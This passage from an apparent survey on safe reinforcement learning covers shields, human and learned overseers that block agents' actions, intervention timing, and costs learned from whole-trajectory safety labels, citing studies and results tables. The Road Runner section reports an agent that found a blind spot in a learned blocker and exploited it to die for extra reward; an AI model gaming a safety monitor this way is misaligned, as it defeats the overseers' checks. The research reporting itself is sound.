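In simulated tests with friction, mass and gravity outside the training range, the shield combined with a safety term in training gave a good balance of return and cost. The shield ran its full check on 7% to 29% of steps, depending on the task. The check starts whenever a hazard is close, even if the proposed action turns out to be safe, so these percentages don't measure how often the shield blocked an action. A designer who labeled an action unsafe every time the check ran would produce many false alarms.

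### When caution blocks learning

On a real pavement, an agent cannot repeat every action in every state. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) assumes only that the designer knows which transitions are possible. The method estimates their probabilities from the agent's experience and, by default, computes a new shield every 1,000 episodes.

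A cautious shield treats an action about which little is known much like one known to be dangerous. If it blocks the action, the agent collects no data on it, so a false alarm may never be corrected. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield on 5% of training steps and choose any action at random, which leaves those steps unprotected. In two of their five simulated environments, agents without this exemption missed routes with higher rewards.

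Extra caution did not always make the final policy safer. In an aircraft task, the agent found a mediocre route early and took it often, which made the estimates for that route more precise. The route therefore appeared safer than ones the agent had barely tried, and the cautious shield kept the agent on it.

The shield's labels also depend on its lookahead, the number of future steps over which it computes risk. In Brorholt and colleagues' crossroads task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, then follows the chosen road for 100 steps. In the gravity task, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well that can pull it in. The figures are averages over 100 training runs.

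| Lookahead | Crossroads, reward | Crossroads, unsafe episodes | Gravity, reward | Gravity, unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 steps | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 75 steps | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 steps | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 steps | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

At the crossroads, a lookahead of 75 steps was no better than one of 6, because both shields allowed the dangerous road. In the gravity task, extending the lookahead from 100 to 200 steps cut the share of unsafe episodes by 2.5 percentage points but reduced the agent's reward by 85%. Whether the longer lookahead is too strict depends on how bad a crash would be.

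### When the shield misreads the state

Even a shield with perfect probabilities gives wrong labels if it looks up the wrong state. If a camera places the agent in row 3 when it is in row 2, the shield lets the agent go east at nine times the calculated risk.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction to replace the single estimate with a set of possible states. The set contains the true state with a probability the user chooses, such as 95%. The shield allows an action only if it would be allowed in every state in the set. If the set contains rows 2 and 3 and the threshold is 1%, no action qualifies. The shield has no fallback for such cases, so another system or a person has to take over.

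The test used a simulated robot in place of an aircraft on a taxiway. A neural network estimated from camera images which of 15 combinations of position and heading the robot was in. With the conformal shield, the robot was generally less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far than with a shield that relied on the network's single best guess. At 95% coverage, it also completed more runs in some settings. At 99% and 99.5%, the prediction sets were larger and the robot often got stuck, which accounts for part of the drop in failures.

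Even with 95% coverage, the chance that every set in a 30-step run contains the true state would be only 21% if errors were independent. The 95% is also an average over images, so coverage can be much lower for some, such as those of the junction with low sun. It holds only for images like those used in calibration, and a shielded agent may visit places that look different. For this reason, Scarbro and colleagues leave a safety guarantee under imperfect perception to future work.

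They do prove a bound for an agent that always knows its state and never gets stuck. If each allowed action has a risk of at most λ, the chance of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

The strictest shield in the taxiing experiment had a λ of 0.1. Over 30 steps, the bound on the probability of a safety violation is 96%, which is almost no guarantee. To keep the bound below 5%, λ would have to be about 0.0017.

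### When the rule is wrong or incomplete

*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a faulty rule with a mine pump. The pump must run when the water is high and stay off when methane is present, because running it then could cause an explosion. The designer assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the rule requires the pump to be on and off at once, and the shield's behaviour is undefined.

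Their system checks for broken assumptions while the agent runs. When it finds one, it pauses the agent, and a program that learns logical rules from examples weakens the assumption to fit what happened. A second program tests whether any controller could still satisfy the safety rule. If none could, the first program weakens the rule as well, and the system builds a new shield. As long as the environment satisfies the revised assumptions, the shield always has an action it can allow and enforces the revised rule. Engineers can read what changed because both versions are logical statements.

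In tests on the mine pump and the Atari game *Seaquest*, Georgescu and colleagues report near-optimal reward and perfect compliance. But compliance means less if the repair weakened the rule. The two original pump rules don't rank floods against explosions, so a person should decide which rule to weaken. Labels from before and after the repair may also have different meanings, which matters if someone later trains a cost model on both.

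Repair starts only when the environment contradicts a written assumption. If a delivery robot's rule covers pedestrians but not glass doors, the robot can smash a door without triggering repair, because no written assumption has been contradicted, and the shield will have labelled the action safe.

### How several unsafe actions become one

Many shields for robots replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Suppose the speed limit near pedestrians is 1 metre per second. Whether the policy proposes 2, 3 or 5, the robot drives at 1 and receives the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026) call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. The learner loses the information that 2 was closer to acceptable than 5.

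The result depends on where the designer puts the shield. If it is part of the environment, the critic learns the value of the proposed speed. All speeds above 1 have the same value, so a perfect critic's output would be flat there and provide no gradient toward lower speeds. In practice the critic always has some error, which can create a slope that the policy can follow.

If the shield is part of the policy, the critic receives only safe speeds, and the learning signal has to pass back through the correction. The executed speed is min(u, 1), where u is the proposed speed. When u is above 1, a small change in it leaves the executed speed unchanged, so the derivative is zero regardless of the critic's quality. The robot can still learn to steer, because the signal disappears only in the direction of the correction.

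A penalty can restore the signal if it grows with the size of the correction. With a penalty of (u − 1)², the policy loses 4 points for proposing 3 and 1 point for proposing 2, so training pushes it to slow down. A fixed penalty of 1 per block would again be the same for every proposal above the limit. Using blocks as 0-or-1 labels has this disadvantage because the labels record that a correction took place but not how large it was.

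Markgraf and colleagues compared placing the shield in the environment with placing it in the policy, using four simulated tasks and seven training runs each. For TD3, an algorithm whose policy outputs a single action, placing the shield in the environment was clearly better on three tasks, and the agent failed to learn in several runs with the shield in the policy. With a suitable penalty added, the best version with the shield in the policy matched or beat the other placement on every task. For A2C, which samples actions at random and uses a critic that estimates the value of states only, they prove that the two placements produce identical updates.

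Penalties did not help in every task, and they slightly reduced A2C's return in a navigation task where the shortest route passes close to obstacles. A penalty for proposing unsafe actions can also push the policy away from safe actions near the boundary, because a policy that samples at random will sometimes cross the boundary.

### Taking the shield away

A policy trained behind a shield may never stop proposing unsafe actions. In Markgraf and colleagues' illustration with a quadrotor, a policy trained without a penalty settled on an action outside the safe set. When the shield is part of the environment, the critic's high value for such an action is correct only while the shield is running. Removing the shield then has the same effect as the recording error Bista warned about. With a pre-shield, the agent never tries the forbidden actions, so it gets no evidence that they are bad.

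Scarbro and colleagues mention that designers may discard a shield after training, but their experiments did not train a policy to test this. Removing the shield is better supported if training also discourages actions that the shield would block. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, compare each proposed action with the one a safe backup policy would take. If the proposed action's expected future cost is higher by more than a set margin, the backup policy takes over. For the learner, the episode ends there with a penalty, so a policy that relies on the backup loses all the reward it could have earned afterwards.

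The paper proves a limit on how unsafe the final policy can be without the shield, and in its simulated tests the policy ran safely on its own. The limit depends on how safe the backup policy is and how well the learner has optimised the penalised task. Unlike the penalty, an ordinary replacement shield gives the agent no incentive to avoid corrections, because the agent continues to earn reward after each one.

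Kwon and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that the training signal matters. Policies trained with their safety term and run without a shield had lower cost than the standard methods, and adding the shield reduced cost further. Those policies had never had a shield, so the result does not show what happens when one is removed.

An operator can estimate the effect of removing the shield by logging each action it blocks. On trips where it blocks nothing, the policy would have acted the same way without it. If 300 trips pass without a block, the share of trips with a block is probably below 1%, as long as conditions stay the same. The log does not show dangers that the shield misses. On a grid where the true chance of a slide is 0.2 but the shield's model assumes 0.1, an agent could drive along row 3 without being blocked, at ten times the risk the shield computes.

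## People who watch the agent and block or stop it

A shield that calculates risk needs a model of the environment and a written safety rule, and for many dangers nobody can supply either. A person watching the agent can often recognise a dangerous action without either one. When the person blocks the action, they prevent the harm and label the action as unsafe. But training can take millions of steps, far more than anyone can watch, so a program eventually has to learn from the person's decisions and take over.

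### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested this plan on three Atari games. Nothing in an Atari game is a real catastrophe, so the researchers chose one outcome in each game to treat as a catastrophe and tried to prevent it from the first step of training.

| Game | Catastrophe | What replaces a blocked action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
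| Pong | The paddle enters a zone near the bottom of the screen | Moving up | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | The same move without firing | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on level 1 | The agent chooses again | 0.0001 deaths per frame |

The overseer could avert all of these outcomes at the last moment, so the job required no skill at the game. Two of the researchers served as overseers, with the games slowed down so that they could watch every frame. Whenever they blocked an action, the agent received a penalty in place of the reward. The computer stored each screen, the proposed action and the overseer's decision.

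After about 4.5 hours, the researchers trained an image classifier, the *blocker*, to reproduce those decisions. It scores each proposed action and blocks the action if the score exceeds a threshold. The researchers favoured a low threshold, accepting false alarms to avoid misses, as long as the agent could still learn the game. The blocker then oversaw the agent for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

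Agents with no oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The Pong blocker even stopped an agent that earlier training had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. But the danger in Pong depends only on the paddle's position, so it is unusually easy to learn to recognize from pictures.

### The blind spot in Road Runner

In Road Runner, where the player runs from a coyote, an agent can gain by dying. If it dies at the right moment, it repeats part of level 1, where it earns more points than on the harder level 2. If the blocker misses one way of dying, the agent can use it to earn extra reward.

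An early version of the blocker kept deaths rare at first, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The agent had learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. Saunders and colleagues think the blocker failed there because the position looked so different from other positions. Random exploration and the extra points were enough for the agent to find it without understanding the blocker.

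They then looked for wrong labels in the 20,000 frames of training data, spent 20 minutes correcting them, and retrained the blocker. The agent's average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight. Few measurements connect label errors so directly to an agent's behaviour. However, they did not also retrain a blocker on the uncorrected labels. A retrained network can make different mistakes, so some of the improvement may have come from retraining itself.

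The researchers looked for the errors by replaying episodes and checking frames where the blocker disagreed with the recorded label. This is quick, but it misses mistakes that the blocker has learned to repeat. At the remaining death rate of 0.0001 per frame, the agent would also still die 1,600 times in 16 million frames.

### An agent that forgot the penalty

Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that were penalized for each catastrophe but never blocked. In Pong and Road Runner, these agents never stopped causing catastrophes, even though the penalty for each one was larger than the most reward an agent could get in an episode.

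In Pong, the researchers traced this to *catastrophic forgetting*, a neural network's tendency to lose what it learned from situations it no longer encounters. Once the agent avoids the forbidden zone, its new experience contains no penalties. Training on that experience keeps changing the network, and the probability of entering the zone can gradually rise until the agent goes in and is penalized again.

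To test this explanation, they counted how often a blocked agent attempted a catastrophe, with learning switched on or off. They also compared an agent that chose actions at random according to its policy's probabilities with one that always took the most probable action.

| Attempted catastrophes per episode | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| Actions chosen at random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
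| Most probable action only | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness did not help while the agent kept learning, which suggests that the cause was the agent forgetting the penalty. After the agent had mastered Pong, its probability of taking a catastrophic action still varied between one in a billion and 0.3. Switching off learning therefore makes the agent safe only if the operator does it when that probability is low. If the blocker stayed in place permanently, the agent could forget the penalty without causing a catastrophe.

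### How many hours a person has to watch

The time needed to collect the labels is

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the overseer took 0.8 seconds per observation, the agent attempted a catastrophe once in 166 observations, and the blocker needed 120 examples of these attempts. The overseer's total time was therefore 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

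After 200,000 frames, the agent had learned to avoid the zone and attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. A person would have to watch it for about 110 days without a break, or 333 eight-hour working days, to collect 120 examples. The safer the agent is at the start, the longer a person must watch to collect enough examples of danger. Anyone training a blocker for an already competent delivery robot would face this problem.

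Blocking can also stop the agent from producing the examples the blocker needs. In Space Invaders, the agent starts on the left. After the overseer blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed beyond that barrier for many episodes and never went under the other two. Saunders and colleagues estimated that labelling would take 70 hours at that rate, so they started some episodes in the middle or on the right of the screen.

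To save time, they suggest having the agent seek out catastrophes early, while a person is watching, or calling the person only when the agent nears a dangerous or unfamiliar state. The second approach is safe only if the program that decides when to call never misses a new danger. Recent work nevertheless gives programs more of this responsibility. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a learned agent decides when to intervene in a robot's training, what to do instead and when to return control, though a person can still take over.

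### Asking about selected actions between episodes

Live oversight also requires the person to react in time. Bennett and colleagues avoid this with SABRE, a method that collects labels between episodes. It starts with a policy known to be safe and a set of candidate safety rules. For the delivery robot, each rule might be that full speed is safe if the nearest pedestrian is more than x metres away, with a different x in each. Each label eliminates the rules that contradict it. If a person has labelled full speed safe at 5 metres and unsafe at 1 metre, the remaining rules have values of x between 1 and 5, so full speed at 3 metres is safe under some of them and unsafe under others.

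The agent may take only actions that all remaining rules allow. Within that limit, SABRE rewards it for reaching states where some of the rules allow an action and others forbid it. After a batch of episodes, SABRE queries the person about those actions in the states the agent saw. The robot can therefore approach a pedestrian slowly, and the person can later say whether full speed would have been safe there, without the robot trying it. Once SABRE has resolved enough of these cases, it trains a policy for the task's own reward, using only actions known to be safe.

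The method guarantees that the agent takes no unsafe action during or after training. With high probability, its reward is also within a user-chosen amount ε of the best safe policy's. The bound on questions grows roughly with log(1/ε) and the bound on episodes grows at least as fast as 1/ε, so reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 about doubles the first but multiplies the second by at least ten. In a small simulated test with 7,000 episodes, SABRE queried roughly 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered, took no unsafe actions and ended with a near-optimal policy.

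In that test, a program that knew the true rule gave the answers. A single wrong answer from a person can break the guarantee. Suppose the true limit is 4 metres, but the person says full speed is safe at 3. That answer eliminates every rule with a limit above 3 metres, including the correct one. All the remaining rules allow full speed at 3.5 metres, so the robot drives at full speed there and SABRE never asks about it. If the person is wrong on 1% of questions, independently each time, the chance that 100 answers are all correct is 37%.

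The guarantee also fails if the true rule is not among the candidates. For example, the safe distance may depend on whether the pedestrian is a child, while every candidate rule treats all pedestrians alike.

### When people decide to intervene

People who supervise a moving robot often intervene for reasons other than danger. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm on three tasks. They estimated the value of every action using a near-optimal policy they had trained for each task. The robot's individual actions were about equally good whether or not the person took over, but its progress had usually stalled or reversed in the steps before a takeover.

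The participants' task was to intervene when the robot seemed unsuccessful or too slow, which partly explains this pattern. Even so, stalled progress predicted interventions poorly. A rule based on it found 61% of the intervention steps in new data, but only 17.5% of the steps it flagged were real interventions. A rule based on bad individual actions did worse, at 45% and 11%.

Drivers also take over for reasons other than danger. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, collected 11,162 takeovers from automated cars in Chinese cities. In the raw logs, 35.8% of takeovers involved navigation, such as a missed right turn, and only 22.3% involved avoiding obstacles. A learner that treated every takeover as a sign of danger would label many missed turns as unsafe.

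People differ in how long they wait before intervening. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices relied on clear signs, such as a robot that had stopped. One participant with intermediate experience gave a robot stuck against a wall 10 to 20 seconds to free itself. That wait may be sensible for a stuck robot, but it would be far too long for a robot rolling towards a road.

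A robot's past performance also affects when people correct it. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise a robot arm that placed coloured shapes in matching holes. Without corrections, the arm would have succeeded in 25% of trials for half the participants and in 75% for the other half. People were more likely to let the weak robot make mistakes and to give the strong robot corrections it did not need. The researchers had expected people to correct the weak robot too often.

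If people judge danger in the same way, misses will be more common early in training and false alarms more common later, as the robot improves. A correction based on error rates from the first week would then become wrong. But people may be less willing to let a dangerous mistake pass than a misplaced shape, which is harmless.

A person may also hesitate to stop a robot because doing so would interrupt someone else. *Somatic Safety* (2025) describes a session in which a dancer moved with a robot while another person held the emergency stop. The operator worried about shutting the robot down while someone was enjoying the work. When she did press the button, she was unsure whether it had worked: "I was thinking, my God, I haven't pressed it properly."

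An agent can still learn something from when a person intervenes. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) found that the timing of corrections helped a program infer early on where a person wanted to move a robot arm. Timing added little when the program had to learn the task's precise constraints, which is closer to learning where danger begins.

### How far people disagree about what is unsafe

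People disagree even when they have time to think. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two experts independently labelled outputs of AI agents that operate phones as safe, unsafe or a failure caused by lack of ability. They agreed on 85% of 158 representative outputs. If each output has one correct label, at least one expert was wrong on the other 15%, so their average error rate was at least 7.5%. Some of the disagreements may have been about ability rather than danger.

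Clear rules can help people agree with a program's labels. For *SafeStage* (2026), reviewers watched 240 videos of robot manipulation, each with a specific safety requirement, and a program checked the same episodes for violations. The reported precision and recall imply that the reviewers and the program agreed on 231. In seven of the other nine, the program found a violation and the reviewer did not. These may be false alarms, but the paper notes that brief contacts and small clearance violations can be hard to see on video.

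Knowing the outcome also changes people's judgements. *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving* (2025) reports an average risk rating of 4.01 for clips that ended 0.4 seconds before a minor accident and 4.61 for clips that showed it. Someone who reviews a recording after a crash may therefore judge more strictly than a supervisor who had to decide beforehand. The ratings depended more on how bad people expected an accident to be than on how likely they thought it was, so a shield that calculates only the probability of a violation would rank the same situations differently.

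### What badly timed interventions do to the policy

When a person intervenes late, the learner can treat the dangerous steps before the takeover as safe because nobody objected to them. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, studied this in simulated driving with human supervisors, who sometimes failed to react in time or waited to see whether the car would recover. The table shows results on a busy four-lane road. A failure means the car collided, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

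| Method | How it uses interventions | Distance travelled | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert Intervention Learning | Treats steps just before a takeover as bad and steps far from one as good | 130 | 100% |
| HG-DAgger | Copies the person's driving during takeovers | 510 | 85% |
| Method of Zhu and colleagues | Also uses the supervisor's rating of how late each takeover was | 928 | 34% |
| The same, with less accurate ratings | Uses the lateness the supervisor was aiming for | 706 | 58% |

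Expert Intervention Learning produced the fastest driving of these methods. Zhu and colleagues explain that it rewards states without interventions, which makes the learned cost too optimistic when people react late. It did not fail as badly at a roundabout and an intersection, where its failure rates of 30% and 44% were slightly lower than HG-DAgger's.

The driving tests compare methods, so the researchers tested the effect of delay separately on a simulated walking robot. A program acted as the supervisor because people could not control the robot well enough. The researchers trained HG-DAgger on equal amounts of data with different delays. The average number of terminations rose from 2.14 with short delays to 4.33 with medium ones and 6.69 with long ones.

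Copying a late correction teaches the policy how to recover from a dangerous situation but not how to avoid it. Ren and colleagues therefore shifted drivers' corrections up to 2.5 seconds earlier and added them to a pool of possible paths. The pool also included the car's own plans, because some takeovers had been unnecessary. They replaced the recorded path only in the six seconds before a takeover, and only if a trained scorer rated another path clearly higher. They tested the resulting policies in scenes reconstructed from real takeovers.

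| Situation | Cases | Success before | Success after copying drivers | Success with adjusted paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 245 | 86.9% | 84.9% | 92.7% |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 57 | 61.4% | 78.9% | 82.5% |
| Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic | 49 | 40.8% | 38.8% | 51.0% |
| Junction | 189 | 67.7% | 74.1% | 77.3% |
| Unprotected left turn | 47 | 42.6% | 63.8% | 72.3% |
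| All | 587 | 70.9% | 75.3% | 81.6% |

Copying drivers helped overall, despite their imperfect timing. It lowered success in two situations, but only by five cases out of 245 and one out of 49, which is weak evidence of harm. The gain from adjusting the paths is much larger. However, the other vehicles in the test followed their recorded paths and could not respond to the car, so success on real roads may differ.

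Intervening too early, on the other hand, can make training less effective. In *TimelyDAgger*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open a drawer and handle an object that lay at an unfamiliar angle. They kept the amount of expert data the same and varied only when the expert took over. The trained robot succeeded 42% of the time when the expert took over immediately and 78% when the expert waited until step 80. An early takeover uses much of the data on steps the robot already performs well, while one that comes too late misses part of what the robot needs to learn. The expert was a program, and the study measured success at the task, so the best takeover time for teaching a skill may be too late to prevent an injury.

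Using each takeover as a penalty can also fail. Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people supervise robots that learned by six methods. One method penalised the states just before a takeover, much as a cost signal would, and failed to learn in the training time allowed. Copying people's corrections worked better but was limited because the corrections were often poor. In recordings from eight supervisors, 30.1% of takeovers moved the robot further from its goal. The most successful method gave the robot a bonus for what happened during a takeover, but not for the steps that led up to it.

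That bonus makes sense when the supervisor is helping with a task, but would be a mistake if the supervisor had pulled the robot away from a child. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends recording the purpose of each intervention, because the robot should learn different things from being pulled away from danger and being shown how to finish a task. It also recommends storing both the action the robot proposed and the one it carried out. A delivery robot's supervisor could have separate buttons for "danger" and "stuck", so that the learner would add a cost only when the supervisor pressed "danger".

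## Labels that come late or cover a whole trajectory

A supervisor who presses "danger" marks roughly when the danger occurred, but many labels don't include that information. For example, an operator might mark a whole trip unsafe because a pedestrian complained that evening, or a hospital record might end with a patient's death, perhaps days after the treatment that contributed to it. In both cases a single binary label covers hundreds of steps, and the learner has to work out which of them to penalise, which is called the *credit-assignment problem*.

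A late label is different from the delays that Alves Neto (2026) surveys in *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays*, where a controller acts on old sensor readings or its commands take effect late. The delivery robot here has current readings and responsive motors, but its label arrives late.

The simplest response is to assign the cost to the last step and let the cost critic learn to predict it from earlier steps. This doesn't affect the Lagrange multiplier, which depends only on total costs. But with a discount factor of 0.99, a cost of 1 that arrives 1,000 steps later adds only about 0.00004 to the predicted cost of the step that caused it. Several methods therefore infer a cost for every step, then run an ordinary constrained learner on the inferred costs.

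### Giving every step its segment's label

In reinforcement learning from safety feedback (RLSF), a method from Chirra and colleagues, an evaluator watches a trajectory and gives each segment one label. A segment can be a single step or a whole episode. The evaluator must label a segment unsafe if any step in it is unsafe.

A network then estimates p, the probability that a given action in a given state is safe. A segment is safe only if all its k steps are, so

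probability that the segment is safe = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k

Training the network until these products match the labels fails on long segments. An untrained network might output 0.5 for every step, and the product of 1,000 such outputs is about 10⁻³⁰¹, which the single-precision arithmetic common in neural networks rounds to zero. The network's predicted chance that the segment is unsafe is then 1. If the label is "unsafe", the prediction matches it exactly and training changes nothing, although the network has not learned which step was dangerous. If the label is "safe", the same prediction is completely wrong. Chirra and colleagues report that the collapsing product makes the training updates unstable.

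They replace the probability that *some* step is unsafe with the probability that *every* step is:

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_k)

This does not describe the label correctly, but its logarithm has a separate term for each step, so nothing collapses. In effect, every step receives its segment's label, and the network learns to classify single steps from labels, some of which are wrong. The paper proves that the new training loss is never smaller than the original one, so reducing it lowers an upper bound on the original.

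With enough data, the best estimate for a step is a simple share:

p = visits in safe segments / visits in all segments

RLSF assigns a cost of 1 if p is below one half. It therefore treats a state and action as unsafe if they occur more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones.

### The harmless corridor

Suppose the delivery robot crosses a harmless corridor once on each of 100 trips, and the evaluator labels whole trips. On 60 trips the robot later drives too close to someone, so the evaluator marks those trips unsafe. The corridor has p = 0.4, and RLSF gives it a cost of 1.

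If 60% of all trips are unsafe, finding that 60% of trips through the corridor are unsafe is no evidence that the corridor itself is unsafe. The same share would apply to the depot gate, or anything else common to every trip. Chirra and colleagues had an extreme version of this problem in a driving simulator, where an untrained policy was so unsafe that every long segment would have had the same label, so they used segments of one step.

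Another 21 safe trips through the corridor can bring the count to 61 safe and 60 unsafe, which drops its cost to 0. But the cost discourages the robot from going that way. RLSF also saves the evaluator's time by showing only trajectories with enough unfamiliar states, so trips through a well-known corridor may never be counted. Shorter segments fix the error more reliably. If the evaluator labels each trip in ten parts, the part with the corridor counts as safe, but the evaluator has to give ten answers per trip instead of one.

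*SafeMIL* (2025) deals with a similar problem by comparing a group of pieces from trajectories known to be bad with a group of pieces from unlabelled trajectories. Many pieces from the bad trajectories are harmless, but if the groups are large enough, the average cost should still be higher in the bad one. If both kinds of trajectory use the corridor equally often, the corridor does not help distinguish the groups, so training does not push its cost up. *OSIL* (2026) also learns a cost for each step, by training a model to predict a higher total cost for the known bad trajectories.

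### Why RLSF errs towards caution

Under RLSF's assumptions, the only possible mistake is the one with the corridor, where a safe step gets a learned cost of 1. An unsafe step makes its whole segment unsafe, so it never occurs in a safe segment. Its p is therefore 0 and its learned cost is 1. Since the learned cost is never lower than the true cost, a policy that keeps the learned cost within the budget also keeps the true cost within it.

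The argument requires an evaluator who never misses a danger, data on every state and action, and a network that reproduces the shares exactly. Suppose a junction is the only danger on 100 trips, and the evaluator overlooks it on 60 of them. The junction then has p = 0.6 and a learned cost of 0. If the evaluator overlooks it on only 30, most of the trips are labelled unsafe, and the junction is correctly learned as dangerous.

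The cut-off of one half provides this tolerance. With a perfect evaluator it would be stricter than necessary, because one crossing in a safe segment would prove the corridor harmless. A rule that relied on such proof would remove most of the over-caution, but if the evaluator missed a danger even once, the rule would treat a deadly junction as safe.

Chirra and colleagues tested whole-episode labels, with a cost budget of zero, on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks in which a robot drives in circles and has to stay inside a boundary. They compared RLSF with two other methods. One was PPO-Lagrangian, trained on the known cost. The other, from *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2023), imitates whole trajectories that are safe and rewarding and steers away from the others, without trying to find which steps were responsible.

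| Method | Point Circle, return | Point Circle, steps in violation | Car Circle, return | Car Circle, steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cost, best run | 45.3 | 0.4% | 14.3 | 0.8% |
| RLSF, mean of six runs | 36.4 | 1.9% | 9.4 | 0.5% |
| Hoang and colleagues, mean of six runs | 22.3 | 35.2% | 6.3 | 4.5% |

Comparing a best run with a mean exaggerates RLSF's disadvantage. RLSF still looks over-cautious in Car Circle, where it had fewer violations than training on the known cost and about two thirds of the return. Raising the budget there improved the return, as it should if the learned cost is too high, but nobody can tell in advance how large an increase is safe. Over-caution does not explain Point Circle, where RLSF had more violations than training on the known cost. The proof does not rule this out, because the trained policy may have failed to reach a learned cost of zero.

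On the tasks with small obstacles, the robot touched the obstacles so briefly that Chirra and colleagues again used one label per step. With those labels and a cost budget of 40, RLSF did well on Point Goal, with a cost of 35.1 and a return of 24.7, compared with 34.2 and 26.2 for the best run with the known cost. Few people would label every step of a robot's training, so this result is better evidence for the learned cost than for whole-trajectory labels.

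In these experiments, a script rather than a person computed the labels from the true cost, so the evaluator made no errors. The tests therefore could not show what happens when an evaluator misses unsafe behaviour.

The learned costs carried over to another robot. Ray and colleagues had conjectured that costs would transfer between tasks. Chirra and colleagues tested a narrower kind of transfer by training a four-legged robot on costs learned from a much simpler robot doing the same task. On the circle task, the four-legged robot had a return of 2.0 and broke the rule on 0.2% of steps with the transferred cost, compared with 2.7 and 0.6% with the true cost. The lower return and fewer violations are consistent with a slightly over-cautious cost.

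### Measuring what each step changes

In *TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025), the labeller marks a whole trajectory unsafe if its total cost exceeds a budget, and the learner knows neither the costs nor the budget. With a budget of 25 close passes, for example, a trip with 20 is labelled safe. RLSF's guarantee doesn't cover such labels, because a trajectory labelled safe can contain unsafe steps.

Their method, TraCeS, trains a network with a memory to estimate the probability that the trajectory so far is safe. The score of a step is the ratio

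probability of safety after the step / probability of safety before it

Each step's score is the estimate after the step divided by the estimate before it, so multiplying the scores gives the probability for the whole trajectory because the intermediate estimates cancel. If the estimate falls from 0.95 to 0.38, the step scores 0.4 and gets most of the blame. Passing through a harmless corridor does not change the estimate, so it scores 1, even if most trajectories that include the corridor end badly. TraCeS can distinguish harmful steps from harmless ones that often precede a bad outcome because its training data include labelled parts of trajectories as well as complete ones.

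The network cannot output a score above 1. Low and Kumar justify this limit by noting that no later action can undo a cost already incurred.

PPO-Lagrangian then needs something it can add up, so the method uses the logarithms of the scores. The aim is that at least 90% of trajectories are safe, and the constraint becomes

average sum of log scores ≥ log 0.9

This constraint is stricter than the aim. If nine trips in ten have a safety probability of 1 and the tenth has 0.01, the average probability is 0.901, which meets the 0.9 threshold. But the average logarithm is −0.46, which is below log 0.9, or −0.105. To satisfy the constraint, the learner would have to make trips like the tenth rarer than about one in 43. The method also discounts later scores, which loosens the constraint again.

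The table shows results for five of the eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, averaged over eight runs. The true budget is 25. The first method receives the cost and the budget, RLSF receives only the budget, and TraCeS receives neither.

| Task | Known cost: return | Known cost: cost | RLSF: return | RLSF: cost | TraCeS: return | TraCeS: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle 1 | 46.6 | 21.5 | 41.9 | 1.6 | 43.2 | 16.2 |
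| Car Circle 1 | 18.3 | 23.5 | 14.3 | 33.8 | 17.4 | 11.3 |
| Ant | 3,313 | 14.4 | 2,221 | 5.8 | 2,885 | 19.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,008 | 2.1 | 2,469 | 0.5 | 2,373 | 22.4 |
| Walker2d | 2,682 | 10.3 | 2,798 | 0.3 | 2,211 | 24.1 |

TraCeS stayed within the budget on average in all twelve tasks that Low and Kumar tried, including four from another simulator. RLSF's cost was usually far below the budget and its return was usually lower than that of TraCeS, as expected from its bias, though on HalfCheetah and Walker2d RLSF had a higher return and a lower cost. RLSF's average cost of 33.8 on Car Circle 1 has a standard deviation of 41.7, so a few bad runs may account for it.

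To get these results, TraCeS used between about 2,700 and 5,800 labelled trajectories per task during training, after its network had reached roughly 95% accuracy on recorded data. Here too, a script produced the labels. At one minute each, 5,000 labels would take a person about 83 hours.

Low and Kumar compared the inferred costs with the true ones and found that stretches with no true cost had low inferred costs. The largest inferred costs came in the five steps right after the true total passed 25. This fits the labels, since the 26th close pass changes the label from safe to unsafe, but it is a poor guide to danger because the 26th pass need not be any worse than the first. The policy and the cost critic also receive the network's memory, so they can learn that a trip is running out of budget.

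### Spreading a stop label backwards

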